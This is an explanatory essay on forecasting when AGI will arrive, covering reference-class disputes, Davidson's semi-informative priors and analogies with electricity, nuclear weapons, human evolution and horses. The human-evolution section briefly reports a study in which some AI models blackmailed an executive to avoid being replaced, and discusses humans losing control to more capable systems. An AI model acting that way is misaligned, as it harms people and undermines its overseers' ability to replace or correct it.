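Hanson's main reply to Yudkowsky was that everyone who reasons about a new thing uses abstractions, which keep some details and ignore others. Someone deciding whether to carry a hammer in a tool kit needs to know its volume and mass, while someone hanging it on a wall cares about its texture and colour. Comparing the hammer with a mask because their textures match would be sensible for decorating the wall but superficial for packing the tool kit. "Intelligence" and "self-improvement" are abstractions too, so a causal argument about AI also depends on whether they keep the right details.

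Hanson cares most about how well grounded the abstractions are. Economists have applied theirs to innovation and growth for decades, whereas Yudkowsky had devised many of his own and few other analysts had adopted them. Hanson wanted Yudkowsky to say what his abstractions leave out and how well they had worked for other people. He also objected that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and had never tried to end the conversation by citing past growth rates. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually didn't do this.

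Yudkowsky answered that people need causal reasoning to choose an abstraction. For example, a three-metre pin has little volume or mass but is a nuisance in a tool kit. People can see that its shape matters too because they can picture packing it. He thought the choice of abstraction also mattered in Hanson's argument, which was nearly complete once it had grouped brains, farming, industry and AI together as "singularities".

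This dispute led them to very different forecasts. Hanson said he gave less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and that Yudkowsky seemed to give more than 10%.

I think both points hold, and together they weaken the case for treating any class as neutral evidence about AGI.

Hanson is right that Yudkowsky's concepts had little track record. But economists' estimates of world output before the last century or two are recent and rough, so economists' concepts have been tested little on hunters and not at all on animal brains.

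### Three possible remedies

Making people choose a reference class before they see its base rate can help stop them from picking a convenient one. This works for railways, where a planner can choose a type of project without knowing its average overrun. With AGI, everyone already knows how the candidate classes turned out, whether they are failed prophecies or economic revolutions that sped up growth. Forecasters can still write down a rule for membership, such as every lasting tenfold increase in the growth rate, and ask somebody else to apply it. That would stop them from adding or dropping eras to suit a conclusion, but they would still have chosen to count growth rates knowing that growth had sped up.

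Manheim recommends consulting several reference classes. In his view, each class comes from a model of the world, so a demographer and a political scientist will choose different classes for Kim Jong-un. Likewise, a dozen AI researchers will offer at least a dozen classes for AI. Reporting the range of resulting forecasts lets readers see how much they depend on the choice of class.

Averaging the classes is riskier because the result depends on how the forecaster divides them. Suppose she takes one in three from Hanson's simple sum and zero from taw's failed prophecies, which gives an average of about 17%. If she then splits the prophecies into religious, political and technological ones, each still at zero, the average of the four classes falls to about 8%, although she has learned nothing new.

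Readers of Manheim's essay suggested weighting the classes by relevance and overlap. One pointed out that the number of possible classes has no clear limit, so it is hard to choose starting weights. Manheim thought weights were better than nothing but trusted a good model more. When he forecast asset prices in tournaments, he took his probabilities from option prices (options are contracts whose value depends on how far traders expect an asset's price to move), and he recalls easily beating forecasters who built their own models from past prices. Nobody has a comparably tested model of when AGI will arrive.

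Yudkowsky proposes listing the events without their labels and asking what they imply. Hanson's reference class then becomes four facts about growth. The largest animal brains doubled every 34 million years, the human population grew from about 10,000 to 4 million over two million years, farming populations doubled about every 900 years, and world output now doubles about every 15 years. Without the word "singularity" to connect them, these facts give much less reason to expect an economy that doubles every two weeks.

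Yudkowsky's own reference class has this problem at least as badly. The appearance of the first self-copying molecule is almost no help in forecasting whether software will do an accountant's whole job by 2036. The failed prophecies are less affected, because they are evidence about human forecasters, who are still making the predictions. But even a bare list of events depends on judgement, since whoever writes it decides which events to include.

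## What do earlier technologies imply about when AGI will arrive?

The fullest attempt to find a base rate for AGI is Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). Davidson asks what probability of AGI by the end of 2036 would be reasonable for someone who has been isolated since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that most people treat as the start of AI research. Each year this person has learned only how much effort has gone into the field and whether it has produced AGI. They know how long other ambitious technologies took, but nothing about chess computers or chatbots. Their probability is a prior that a better-informed forecaster can adjust.

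### Laplace's rule of succession

Davidson starts from a puzzle that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace posed about the sun. If all you know is that the sun has risen on each of N days, how likely is it to rise tomorrow? Three sunrises in three days don't justify certainty about a fourth. Laplace assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value of that chance is equally likely beforehand. The probability of another sunrise is then (N + 1) / (N + 2). This equals the share of successes in the record after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

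After 64 years without AGI, from 1956 to 2020, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance that AGI arrives in the next year and about a 20% chance that it arrives in the sixteen years to the end of 2036.

Davidson thinks this is far too high, because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research. Epoch AI points out that, under this rule, the people at Dartmouth should have been 91% confident of success within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, and a forecaster who starts out that optimistic will still be too optimistic after 64 years of failure. The rule's answer also depends on the unit of time. Counting in months instead of years raises the 91% to 99%.

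Davidson's solution is to replace the 50% with a lower first-trial probability, f. He keeps the one imaginary success but increases the number of imaginary failures to 1/f − 1. If f is 1/300, the forecaster starts as if they had already seen 299 failures and one success. After n real failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1 / (1/f + n). When the forecaster combines these yearly chances over k years, as in the earlier example with 2% a year, most of the terms cancel, leaving this chance of success:

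P = k / (1/f − 1 + n + k)

For a forecast made at the end of 2020, n is 64 and k is 16. Laplace's f of 1/2 gives 16/81, or 20%, as before. An f of 1/300 gives 16/379, or 4%.

The 64 years without AGI lower the second forecast by only about one percentage point. A forecaster who ignored these real failures and kept the yearly chance at 1 in 300 would get 5.2%. People who think AGI very unlikely by 2036 therefore need a reason other than the failures so far. A forecast of 1.5% requires an f of about 1/1000, which means giving AGI, as of 1956, only a 50% chance of arriving within 999 years.

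The number of imaginary successes, which controls how quickly failures reduce the yearly chance, has less effect than f. Davidson prefers a value between 0.5 and 1, and using 0.5 lowers the estimate from 4.2% to 3.6%.

The forecast also depends on the starting date. Someone could argue for starting in about 5000 BC, because people have tried to automate their work since then. Davidson weights each year by the technological progress made in it, since technology advanced much more slowly in the ancient world. The seven thousand years before 1956 then count as only 139 modern years, and the forecast is 3.1%, compared with 0.2% if every year counts equally. Starting in 2000, about when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable, gives 4.8%.

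### Setting the first-trial probability

Davidson uses four reference classes to choose f. Two of them concern STEM fields (science, technology, engineering and mathematics).

| Reference class | What it implies for f | Davidson's view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious STEM field set out to build | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
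| Transformative technologies that STEM fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Weakly informative |
| Past developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

For the first class, Davidson lists 11 advances, which took a median of 75 years to complete. If AGI were typical of them, f would be about 1/76 and the chance of AGI by 2036 about 10%. But the list suffers from selection bias, because he drew it from fields that succeeded. In his cautious estimate, Davidson allows for the missing failures by giving AGI a 25% chance in its first century, which corresponds to an f of 1/300 and a median wait of 299 years. This correction more than halves the 2036 forecast, and it is based on judgement rather than a count of fields that failed.

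Hanson's *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) opens by contrasting papers that state their key assumptions at the start with papers in which readers have to search for them. The size of this correction is an assumption worth finding.

The second class is a check on the method. Suppose STEM fields are trying to build ten transformative technologies. If each had an f of 1/50, a forecaster should expect nearly two of them within the first ten years. Transformative technologies don't arrive that often, so f must be lower. Davidson has very little confidence in the exact limits he derives this way.

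For the third class, he assumes that history contains two transformative developments and that the chance of another in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. AGI must be less likely than a transformative development of any kind, so this class gives only an upper limit on AGI's probability. The class also has very few members, possibly none if AGI would change the world more than anything before it.

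Mathematical conjectures are the reference class with the best data. The research group AI Impacts collected notable conjectures without choosing them for difficulty, and found that an unsolved one had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. But proving a conjecture probably has little in common with building AGI, so the class with the best data is not the most relevant one, as in the court case about the heroin smuggler.

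Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and does not combine them with a formula. He favours an f between 1/1000 and 1/100, which gives forecasts from 1.5% to 8.9%, and he would choose 1/300 if he had to name one value. (Epoch AI's explainer gives his best guess for f as 4%, but that is the resulting forecast for 2036. The value of f is about 0.33%.)

### Counting researchers and computing power

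A year in which ten people work on AI is probably less likely to produce AGI than a year in which a hundred thousand do. Davidson therefore uses two other units of effort, which he calls trials. The first is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He uses percentages because he has little idea whether AGI needs thousands of researcher-years or billions, and because ideas tend to get harder to find as a field advances.

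The number of researchers in the United States, across all fields, grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014. Davidson treats that as normal growth, and the calendar version would be right if AI research had grown at the same rate. It seems to have grown faster. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers, the best measure available to him, rose by about 11% a year over two decades. At that rate, each year contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a normal one. The 64 failed years then count as 159, the 16 remaining years as 40, and the formula gives 40 / (299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

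The other unit is a 1% increase in compute, the amount of calculation used to train the largest AI system so far. Davidson estimates how much compute is equivalent to a given amount of research from a seven-year period in which better algorithms cut the compute needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold, while total researcher-years roughly doubled. A 44-fold cut is about five and a half halvings, so he treats one doubling of researcher-years as equivalent to about five doublings of compute. This gives 11%, averaged over a low and a high forecast of spending.

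He also derives f from biology in two ways. In one version, AGI has an even chance of arriving by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs by age 30, about 10^24 operations. In the other, it has an even chance by the time a run uses as much as the nervous systems of all animals performed during evolution, about 10^41. For this second version, he starts counting only at 10^21 operations, enough to run a brain-sized system for two weeks while developers look for bugs. The two versions give about 12% and 17%, respectively.

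A final version spreads most of the probability evenly over the powers of ten between 10^21 and 10^41 and gives 22%. Davidson doesn't literally believe any of the biological hypotheses, but he weights all four compute versions equally and arrives at about 15%.

| Unit of effort | Low f | Central f | High f | High f and a later start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% increases in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
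| 1% increases in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The low and high columns also use lower and higher growth forecasts for research and compute. A later start raises the figures, especially when f is high, because it removes most of the failures from the record.

Davidson's central estimate is a weighted average of these rules and includes some probability that AGI is impossible. It is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. His low and high estimates for 2036 are 1% and 18%.

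### The same forecast at the end of 2026

If nobody builds AGI before the end of 2026, n becomes 70 and k becomes 10. With f still at 1/300, the calendar version gives 10 / (299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6%, down from 4.2% six years earlier.

Nearly all of this drop comes from having less time before the deadline. The chance of success in the next year alone has barely changed, from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. AI systems improved greatly over those six years, but the calculation doesn't account for this because its only evidence about progress is that AGI has not arrived. Davidson deliberately left out the achievements of AI research. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term figures too high, since the systems of the day were nowhere near AGI, but the same omission could now easily make them too low.

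The researcher-year version falls too, from 8% to 5%, if the field has kept growing by 11% a year. Davidson also calculated that his overall estimate would fall from 8% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

The compute version depends on spending, which has risen much faster than Davidson's lower forecasts. When he wrote, the largest training run, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million. He assumed that the largest run by 2036 would cost $100 million in his conservative forecast, $1 billion in his central one and $100 billion in his aggressive one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4, the successor to GPT-3, had cost more than $100 million to train. In 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said that some models then in training cost about $1 billion. These figures may include more than the compute for a single run, but they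 suggest that spending passed the conservative figure more than a decade early and probably reached the central one soon afterwards.

In Davidson's framework, past growth in compute can lower the forecast probability of AGI, because growth that has not produced AGI counts as a series of failures.

In the version where a doubling of researcher-years is worth five doublings of compute, an f of 1/300 means an even chance of AGI once compute has grown by about 27.3 powers of ten from its 1956 level. Compute had grown by 17.7 powers of ten by 2020, and it would grow by another 4.3 by 2036 if spending reached $1 billion and the price of compute fell a hundredfold. Using the same formula as before, with powers of ten in place of years, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be roughly 4.3 / (27.3 + 17.7 + 4.3), or about 9%.

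Suppose that the largest run already costs $1 billion at the end of 2026 and that compute has become cheaper at the steady rate this implies. About 3.1 of those 4.3 powers of ten would then have passed without AGI. If spending stays at $1 billion, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 2.5%. If spending climbs to $100 billion, the chance is about 6%, whereas a forecaster who in 2020 had expected it to reach that level would have said 12%. With the same rise in spending, the chance in the version that uses evolution falls from 22% to about 11%.

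A forecaster who updates the compute version counts the failures from six years of rising investment in full but ignores the partial successes that attracted the investment. This is strange, since companies presumably spent more because earlier spending had produced better systems. Davidson says that $100 billion is plausible only if earlier investment produces promising results. He also admits that his models do not treat growth in the number of researchers as evidence of progress, although it is.

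### Objections to the framework

AI research does not consist of repeated draws from one barrel, to use Yudkowsky's comparison. A LessWrong reader commenting on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* doubted that a "first trial" can be clearly defined and called the prior useless. Davidson agrees that a constant yearly chance of AGI is unrealistic, since AGI could hardly have arrived in 1957. He discusses the problem in a reply to two of his academic reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, and in the report's twelfth appendix.

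Davidson answers that a forecaster can drop the trials and use the formula to describe directly how much total effort AGI might require. The formula then only has to spread probability sensibly over the possible amounts. He argues that any other reasonable spread would change the forecast by less than a factor of two if the forecaster kept the same views about how hard AGI is, how much to learn from failure and how fast effort will grow. For example, the 4.2% would become 5.3% if the chance stayed level from year to year instead of declining.

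He also tests models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, which makes early success much less likely. If the chance of AGI arriving in its first century stays at 25%, the probability removed from the early years moves to later ones. This raises the forecast for 2036 to 5.4% with two required achievements and 6.9% with a hundred.

The factor of two holds only for a forecaster who doesn't know how many achievements remain. Under Laplace's rule, the 20% chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 4% if two independent achievements are still missing, and to 0.8% if three are. Davidson deliberately excludes such knowledge, and he concedes that his argument in the appendix is not watertight. But a forecaster in 2026 has some idea of what AI systems still can't do, and judging by Davidson's figures, this knowledge could matter more than anything in the prior.

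Forecasters also risk double-counting how ambitious a goal AGI is. Davidson chose a low f partly because AGI requires many different abilities, so lowering the result again because those abilities must all come together uses the same fact again. Davidson avoids this by holding the 25% fixed when he adds achievements to the model. Someone who thinks AGI needs unusually many achievements should make a single adjustment, by lowering the 25% itself.

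The choice of f is the hardest part to defend, as Davidson says. Reviewers suggested other reference classes, such as hard business problems and ancient ambitions like immortality, teleportation and cheaply turning lead into gold. The ancient ambitions would give a much lower f. Davidson replies to a similar worry that no serious research field has alchemy as a central aim, whereas most experts think AGI is feasible and human beings show that general intelligence is possible. This is a good reason to treat AGI differently from alchemy, but it doesn't settle whether f should be 1/100 or 1/1000, a choice that changes the forecast sixfold.

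The method is also not very sensitive to the exact definition of AGI. Making the definition slightly easier to meet would probably change neither Davidson's broad judgements about ambitious technologies nor the forecast based on them.

One academic reviewer called the report the most serious attempt they had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive, but would not bet money on its conclusions. The reviewer objected to expressing so much ignorance as a single probability. People would give a 50% chance of heads to both a coin they know to be fair and a coin they know nothing about, although they should be much less confident in the second figure. The reviewer preferred to weight several different forecasts and choose actions that avoid serious regret under any of them.

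Davidson replied with an example in which this would change a decision. In it, funding AI safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while doing nothing is worth 1 either way. If four of five equally weighted forecasts are that AGI is far away, funding the research is worth 0.6 on average, so a person who maximises average value would do nothing. But doing nothing would lose 2 if AGI were near, while funding the research would lose only 1 if AGI were far away, so a person who wants to minimise the largest possible regret would fund it.

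Davidson suggested testing his method on the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century, to see whether it would have given them sensible probabilities. He left that test for future work, so his method lacks a track record like the one reference classes have for railways.

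## How does an analogy support a forecast, and what do the analogies for AI predict?

Davidson's method estimates the probability of AGI but doesn't describe what would happen as it arrived. People who want to predict that usually compare AI with something more familiar, such as electricity or nuclear weapons. Such a comparison supports a forecast only if whatever caused the outcome in the old case is also present in the new one.

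### More than a resemblance

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that there might be life on other planets because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on an axis and, in several cases, have moons. The Earth is the source of this analogy and another planet is its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyses such arguments with terms that John Maynard Keynes introduced in 1921. Known similarities make up the positive analogy and known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of facts about the source that may or may not hold for the target. Forecasting by analogy means predicting that the target will share something in the neutral analogy, which in Reid's case was life.

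Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy's prediction, because many of them are irrelevant to it. For example, "has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that gives us no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore proposed in 1966 that the similarities must be causally connected to the predicted feature. Reid would have needed a reason to think that having a moon, say, helps to make a planet habitable. Hesse also rejected an analogy if the target turned out to lack something essential to the source. Physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat to a flowing fluid. They later discovered that the total amount of heat can change, unlike that of a fluid, which in Hesse's view made the analogy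 unacceptable.

Her causal condition is slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity produced in the laboratory, such as its colour and crackle, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to points, but the number of shared properties made the prediction reasonable. He could also propose an experiment to test it, whereas a forecaster who compares AI with electricity may have to wait decades for the result.

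Gentner's structure-mapping theory describes how people get from a comparison to a prediction. People first match the parts that play the same role, such as charging points and petrol stations in the earlier example of electric cars. They then carry over to the new case whatever else belongs to the same system of relations in the old one, here the limit that refuelling places on how fast cars spread. The matching also makes some differences stand out. Drivers can charge a car at home, but hardly anyone had a petrol pump at home. This difference weakens the forecast because it makes electric cars less dependent on public charging points than petrol cars were on petrol stations.

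People prefer analogies in which a whole system of causal relations matches. This preference is a useful guide but can mislead. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than ancient Mars was, because ancient Mars was warmer. Yet life was more likely on ancient Mars, because the Antarctic microbes survive despite the cold. A forecaster therefore has to know whether each shared feature promotes or hinders the outcome.

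Even a good analogy may show only that an idea deserves investigation, without making it very probable. Darwin compared natural selection with the selective breeding of animals, and thought the comparison made his theory probable only "in some very slight degree". That was enough to justify checking whether the theory explained the facts.

### How well do analogies forecast?

People tend to use an analogy that comes to mind and rarely search for the one with the best causal match. They more easily recall cases that are superficially similar. Gentner describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino in which participants had to argue persuasively about a situation that had the same underlying structure as a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% of them used the film as an analogy when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when it didn't. Experts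 are better at recalling cases with the same underlying structure.

Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis to give further reasons why political leaders choose particular analogies. Leaders favour analogies with events they experienced themselves, events that marked their generation, and the last war. They also use analogies to justify what they already want to do. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the British prime minister Anthony Eden compared Egypt's President Nasser with Hitler in a letter asking President Eisenhower to support military action.

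Green and Armstrong suspected in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004) that people stop searching once they find an analogy that supports their forecast. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport in Maine, it used the British port of Milford Haven as its only analogy. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated for long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later a supertanker ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

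Green and Armstrong's remedy was a procedure they called structured analogies. An expert lists as many similar past cases as possible, notes how each resembles the new case and differs from it, and scores its similarity from 0 to 10. The expert also says which outcome each past case implies for the new one. An administrator then forecasts the outcome implied by the case the expert rated most similar.

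To test the procedure, they gave experts short descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguised where necessary. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a quarrel between two countries over water. For each one, the experts chose from three to six possible outcomes.

| Source of forecast | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Experts using unaided judgement | 32% |
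| Structured analogies, all experts who recalled at least one | 46% |
| Only one analogy recalled | 38% |
| Two or more recalled | 56% |
| Two or more recalled, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The 46% leaves out 44 forecasts from experts who received the procedure but couldn't think of an analogy. Green and Armstrong counted those forecasts as unaided, and about 34% of them were correct. Including them lowers the figure for everyone who received the procedure to roughly 42%, which is still a useful improvement on 32%.

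The advantage of having several analogies is harder to interpret. Experts who recalled more of them may have known more about such conflicts, and the administrator's rule usually relied on only the closest one. When Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all the analogies, only 39% or 40% of the forecasts were correct. The experts' general experience made little difference, and those with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest.

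Letting a rule make the final forecast seems to have helped. In the 22 cases where experts' predictions contradicted their own analogies, the experts were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time. But the study covered only eight conflicts, and results varied between them. With structured analogies, 92% of forecasts about the water dispute were correct, but only 8% of forecasts about the takeover were, below the 25% expected from guessing.

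Later results were less impressive. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts to forecast the uptake of two government schemes, one subsidising students' laptops and the other teaching parents about internet safety. A simplified version of structured analogies, in which the experts made the final forecasts themselves, improved accuracy by only 8.4% over unaided judgement. The Delphi method, in which experts revise their forecasts after seeing an anonymous summary of the group's answers, improved it by 27%. A face-to-face discussion improved it by 54.4%, but this was a single group of five people talking over dinner. They also exchanged analogies, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the analogies and how much from the discussion.

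Nikolopoulos and colleagues found that accuracy seemed to rise when experts recalled two or three analogies. A University of Manchester thesis, *Forecasting the Effectiveness of Policy Implementation Strategies* (2011), found that the number recalled had no apparent effect on accuracy.

*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) studied private-equity investment decisions and found that forecasts based on a reference class of analogies performed better than those based on a few cases familiar to the decision maker. In an experiment described in McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, a private-equity team expected a return of about 50% on an investment, then found that this was more than double the return on the most similar investments. The comparison gave the team a reason to doubt its forecast, but the article does not give the final return, so we can't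 tell how far off the forecast was.

Lovallo and colleagues also tested similarity-based forecasting on film revenues, and it beat regression models. Forecasters using this method ask people to rate how similar a new case is to many past ones, then combine the ratings statistically. A simple version uses a weighted average. If earlier films earned $20 million, $50 million and $200 million and score 6, 3 and 1 for similarity, the forecast is $47 million. A producer who remembered only the biggest hit would expect $200 million. The head of one large studio told McKinsey Quarterly that he usually compared a new film with one other, and had never used more than two.

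A forecaster who lacks a large set of comparable cases can still examine each analogy more carefully. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) summarises a method for doing this that Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Decision makers first separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they merely presume. They then list likenesses and differences between the present and the past case. May advised further discussion unless they could find at least three of each. Neustadt and May also recommended asking what new evidence would change a presumption.

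Their example of good practice was the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy and his advisers examined several analogies closely and dropped some, including the Berlin blockade. They kept the comparison between a surprise American air strike on Cuba and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, which helped persuade Kennedy against the strike. The case shows how leaders can use the method, but a crisis that ended well is weaker evidence for it than Green and Armstrong's experiment.

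Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013), in *Deciding How to Decide*, recommend using multiple analogies when a company lacks a full causal model and cannot predict the range of outcomes. They suggest that McDonald's, facing public anger over obesity, might learn from tobacco, firearms and gambling companies. AGI forecasters are in a similar position, but the analogies they might use differ more from one another than those industries do.

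### Electricity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They use "normal" to mean that people can keep the technology under control and that it changes the economy only as fast as organisations can adapt, not that it is unimportant.

The economic historian Paul David explained in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) why American factories at first gained little from electricity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Early adopters replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange machines in the order of the work. Electric motors supplied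 less than 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, and about half by around 1920. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s.

A general-purpose technology brings its benefits only when people reorganise work around it, and this is the relation that carries over to AI. The table compares the two cases using Keynes's terms.

| Factory electrification | AI in firms | Type of analogy |
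|---|---|---|
| Almost every industry could use it | Almost every industry can use it | Positive |
| Owners first put motors into factories designed for steam | Many firms first add chatbots to existing jobs | Positive |
| Users needed wiring, motors and often new buildings | Most users already have a computer and an internet connection | Negative |
| Motors could not redesign a factory | AGI could help redesign an office | Negative |
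| The largest gains followed reorganisation | Not yet known | Neutral |

The difference in the fourth row is the most serious because it affects the cause of the delay. If software could plan and carry out much of the reorganisation, firms might no longer need decades to adapt. Scott Alexander, writing with members of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, makes a related objection in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He points out that professionals already use chatbots without waiting for their institutions to adapt, and argues that AI that can do AI research could improve much faster than earlier technologies.

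Adoption data partly support each side. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, so the number doubled about every eight months. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from just under 4% in autumn 2023 to about 10% in autumn 2025, doubling about every year and a half. The two measures are not directly comparable, because a person counts as a ChatGPT user after asking one question in a week, and the Census figure covers only American firms, most of them small.

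Rapid growth in users is also compatible with David's explanation, which is about how people organise work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but the results implied that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. It would be better evidence against their forecast if firms reorganised whole departments around AI within a year or two and became much more productive.

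The analogy matters less to the 2036 question than its supporters and critics might expect, because Davidson's definition requires that AGI exist and be affordable, not that firms have adopted it. AGI could therefore exist in 2036 while most offices still work much as they did before.

### Nuclear weapons

People who expect a sudden change often compare AI with the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of useful atomic energy as "moonshine". Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945. The research group AI Impacts estimated that nuclear weapons increased explosive power per kilogram by as much as several thousand years of progress at the earlier rate would have. It found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, so whether the bomb counts as a sudden jump depends on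 the measure.

A threshold causes the jump. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split others. If each fission causes k further fissions on average and k is below 1, one initial fission leads to an average total of 1 / (1 − k) fissions, including the first, which is 2 if k is 0.5 and 10 if k is 0.9. Once k exceeds 1, the reaction grows exponentially until something stops it. The corresponding forecast for AI is that progress may look manageable until AI systems can improve their successors enough that each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar size.

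The main difference is that physicists could measure the neutrons and calculate the threshold. AI researchers cannot measure as reliably how much one improvement contributes to the next, and each new system also needs chips, electricity and experiments. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, its AI system for designing algorithms, had found a change that cut the training time of the company's Gemini models by 1%. This shows that the feedback exists but not how strong it will become, since AlphaEvolve was an early system and the figure covers only one part of AI development.

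People who use the analogy often also predict that governments can control AI by controlling a scarce material. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to enriched uranium, but a trained model, unlike a bomb, is a file that anyone can copy. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1, a reasoning model, available to download. It performed about as well on several tests as a model OpenAI had released in full the month before.

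If AI has a threshold like the one for uranium, modest economic effects in 2034 would be only weak evidence against AGI by the end of 2036. But the analogy gives no reason to expect AI to cross the threshold before that date rather than after it.

### Humans among other species

Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees' brains, yet humans decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. Yudkowsky generally refuses to argue about AI by analogy, but he has used human evolution as evidence that modest changes in a brain can have enormous effects. In this analogy, greater general intelligence brings power over other species' circumstances, whatever those species want. Applied to AI, it suggests that a small improvement could greatly increase what a system can do, and that humans could lose control to systems more capable than themselves.

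In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disputes the first forecast. He argues that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so they could remain very bad at it even when a small change would have made them much better. AI companies are constantly trying to make their systems more useful and would probably find such a change earlier. Christiano therefore expects somewhat weaker AI to transform the economy before the most powerful AI arrives. Many people were already using imperfect systems in 2025, which fits his account better than a leap from nearly useless to overwhelmingly powerful, but doesn't rule out a later leap.

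The second forecast depends on AI systems having goals that conflict with ours. Humans inherited their drives from ancestors that competed to survive and reproduce, whereas developers train AI systems to be useful. That difference may not be enough to prevent conflict. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models from several companies control of email accounts at fictional firms, and some models blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. The researchers had designed the situations to leave few other options, so the results show that such behaviour is possible but don't measure how common it would be.

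The analogy has no bearing on whether AGI will exist by the end of 2036. It concerns who would be in control afterwards.

### Horses

In the 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses, which lost their place in the economy once machines could do the same work more cheaply. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee examine the comparison in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015). The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to about 21 million, even as railways and the telegraph spread. By 1960, after cars, lorries and tractors arrived, only about 3 million remained.

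A forecaster in 1900 could have pointed to sixty years in which new machines had increased the demand for horses. Trains replaced horses on long journeys but increased the amount of goods that horses hauled to and from stations. Motor vehicles then took over that work too. The analogy suggests that AI could first do part of a job, making the rest of the work more valuable, and later do all of it, so employment could stay high until shortly before it fell.

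The fall would be as severe as it was for horses only if machines could do the work for less than a person needs to live on. An owner stops keeping a horse when a tractor does the same work for less than the cost of the horse's feed. A program that did an accountant's job for an accountant's salary would meet Davidson's definition of AGI, but the accountant could still compete by accepting slightly lower pay.

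The largest difference between people and horses is that people can own machines, vote for taxes and benefits, and prefer to buy some services from other people. This affects how people would live after losing their jobs more than whether employers would replace them.

American data from 2025 were mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption in the labour market as a whole. Both findings are compatible either with AI continuing mostly to complement workers or with AI starting to replace them. High employment in 2035 would be poor evidence that AGI was more than a year away.

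### Why analogies rarely supply a date

The same causal relation can hold in two cases that develop at very different speeds. To get a date from an analogy, a forecaster must also assume that the old case's timescale applies to AI and decide which event in AI corresponds to the old case's beginning. The table uses two starting points: 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

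| Interval in the old case | Length | Counting from 2012 | Counting from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of fission to the first bomb | 6.6 years | 2019 | 2029 |
| First central power stations to half of factory power | About 40 years | 2052 | 2062 |
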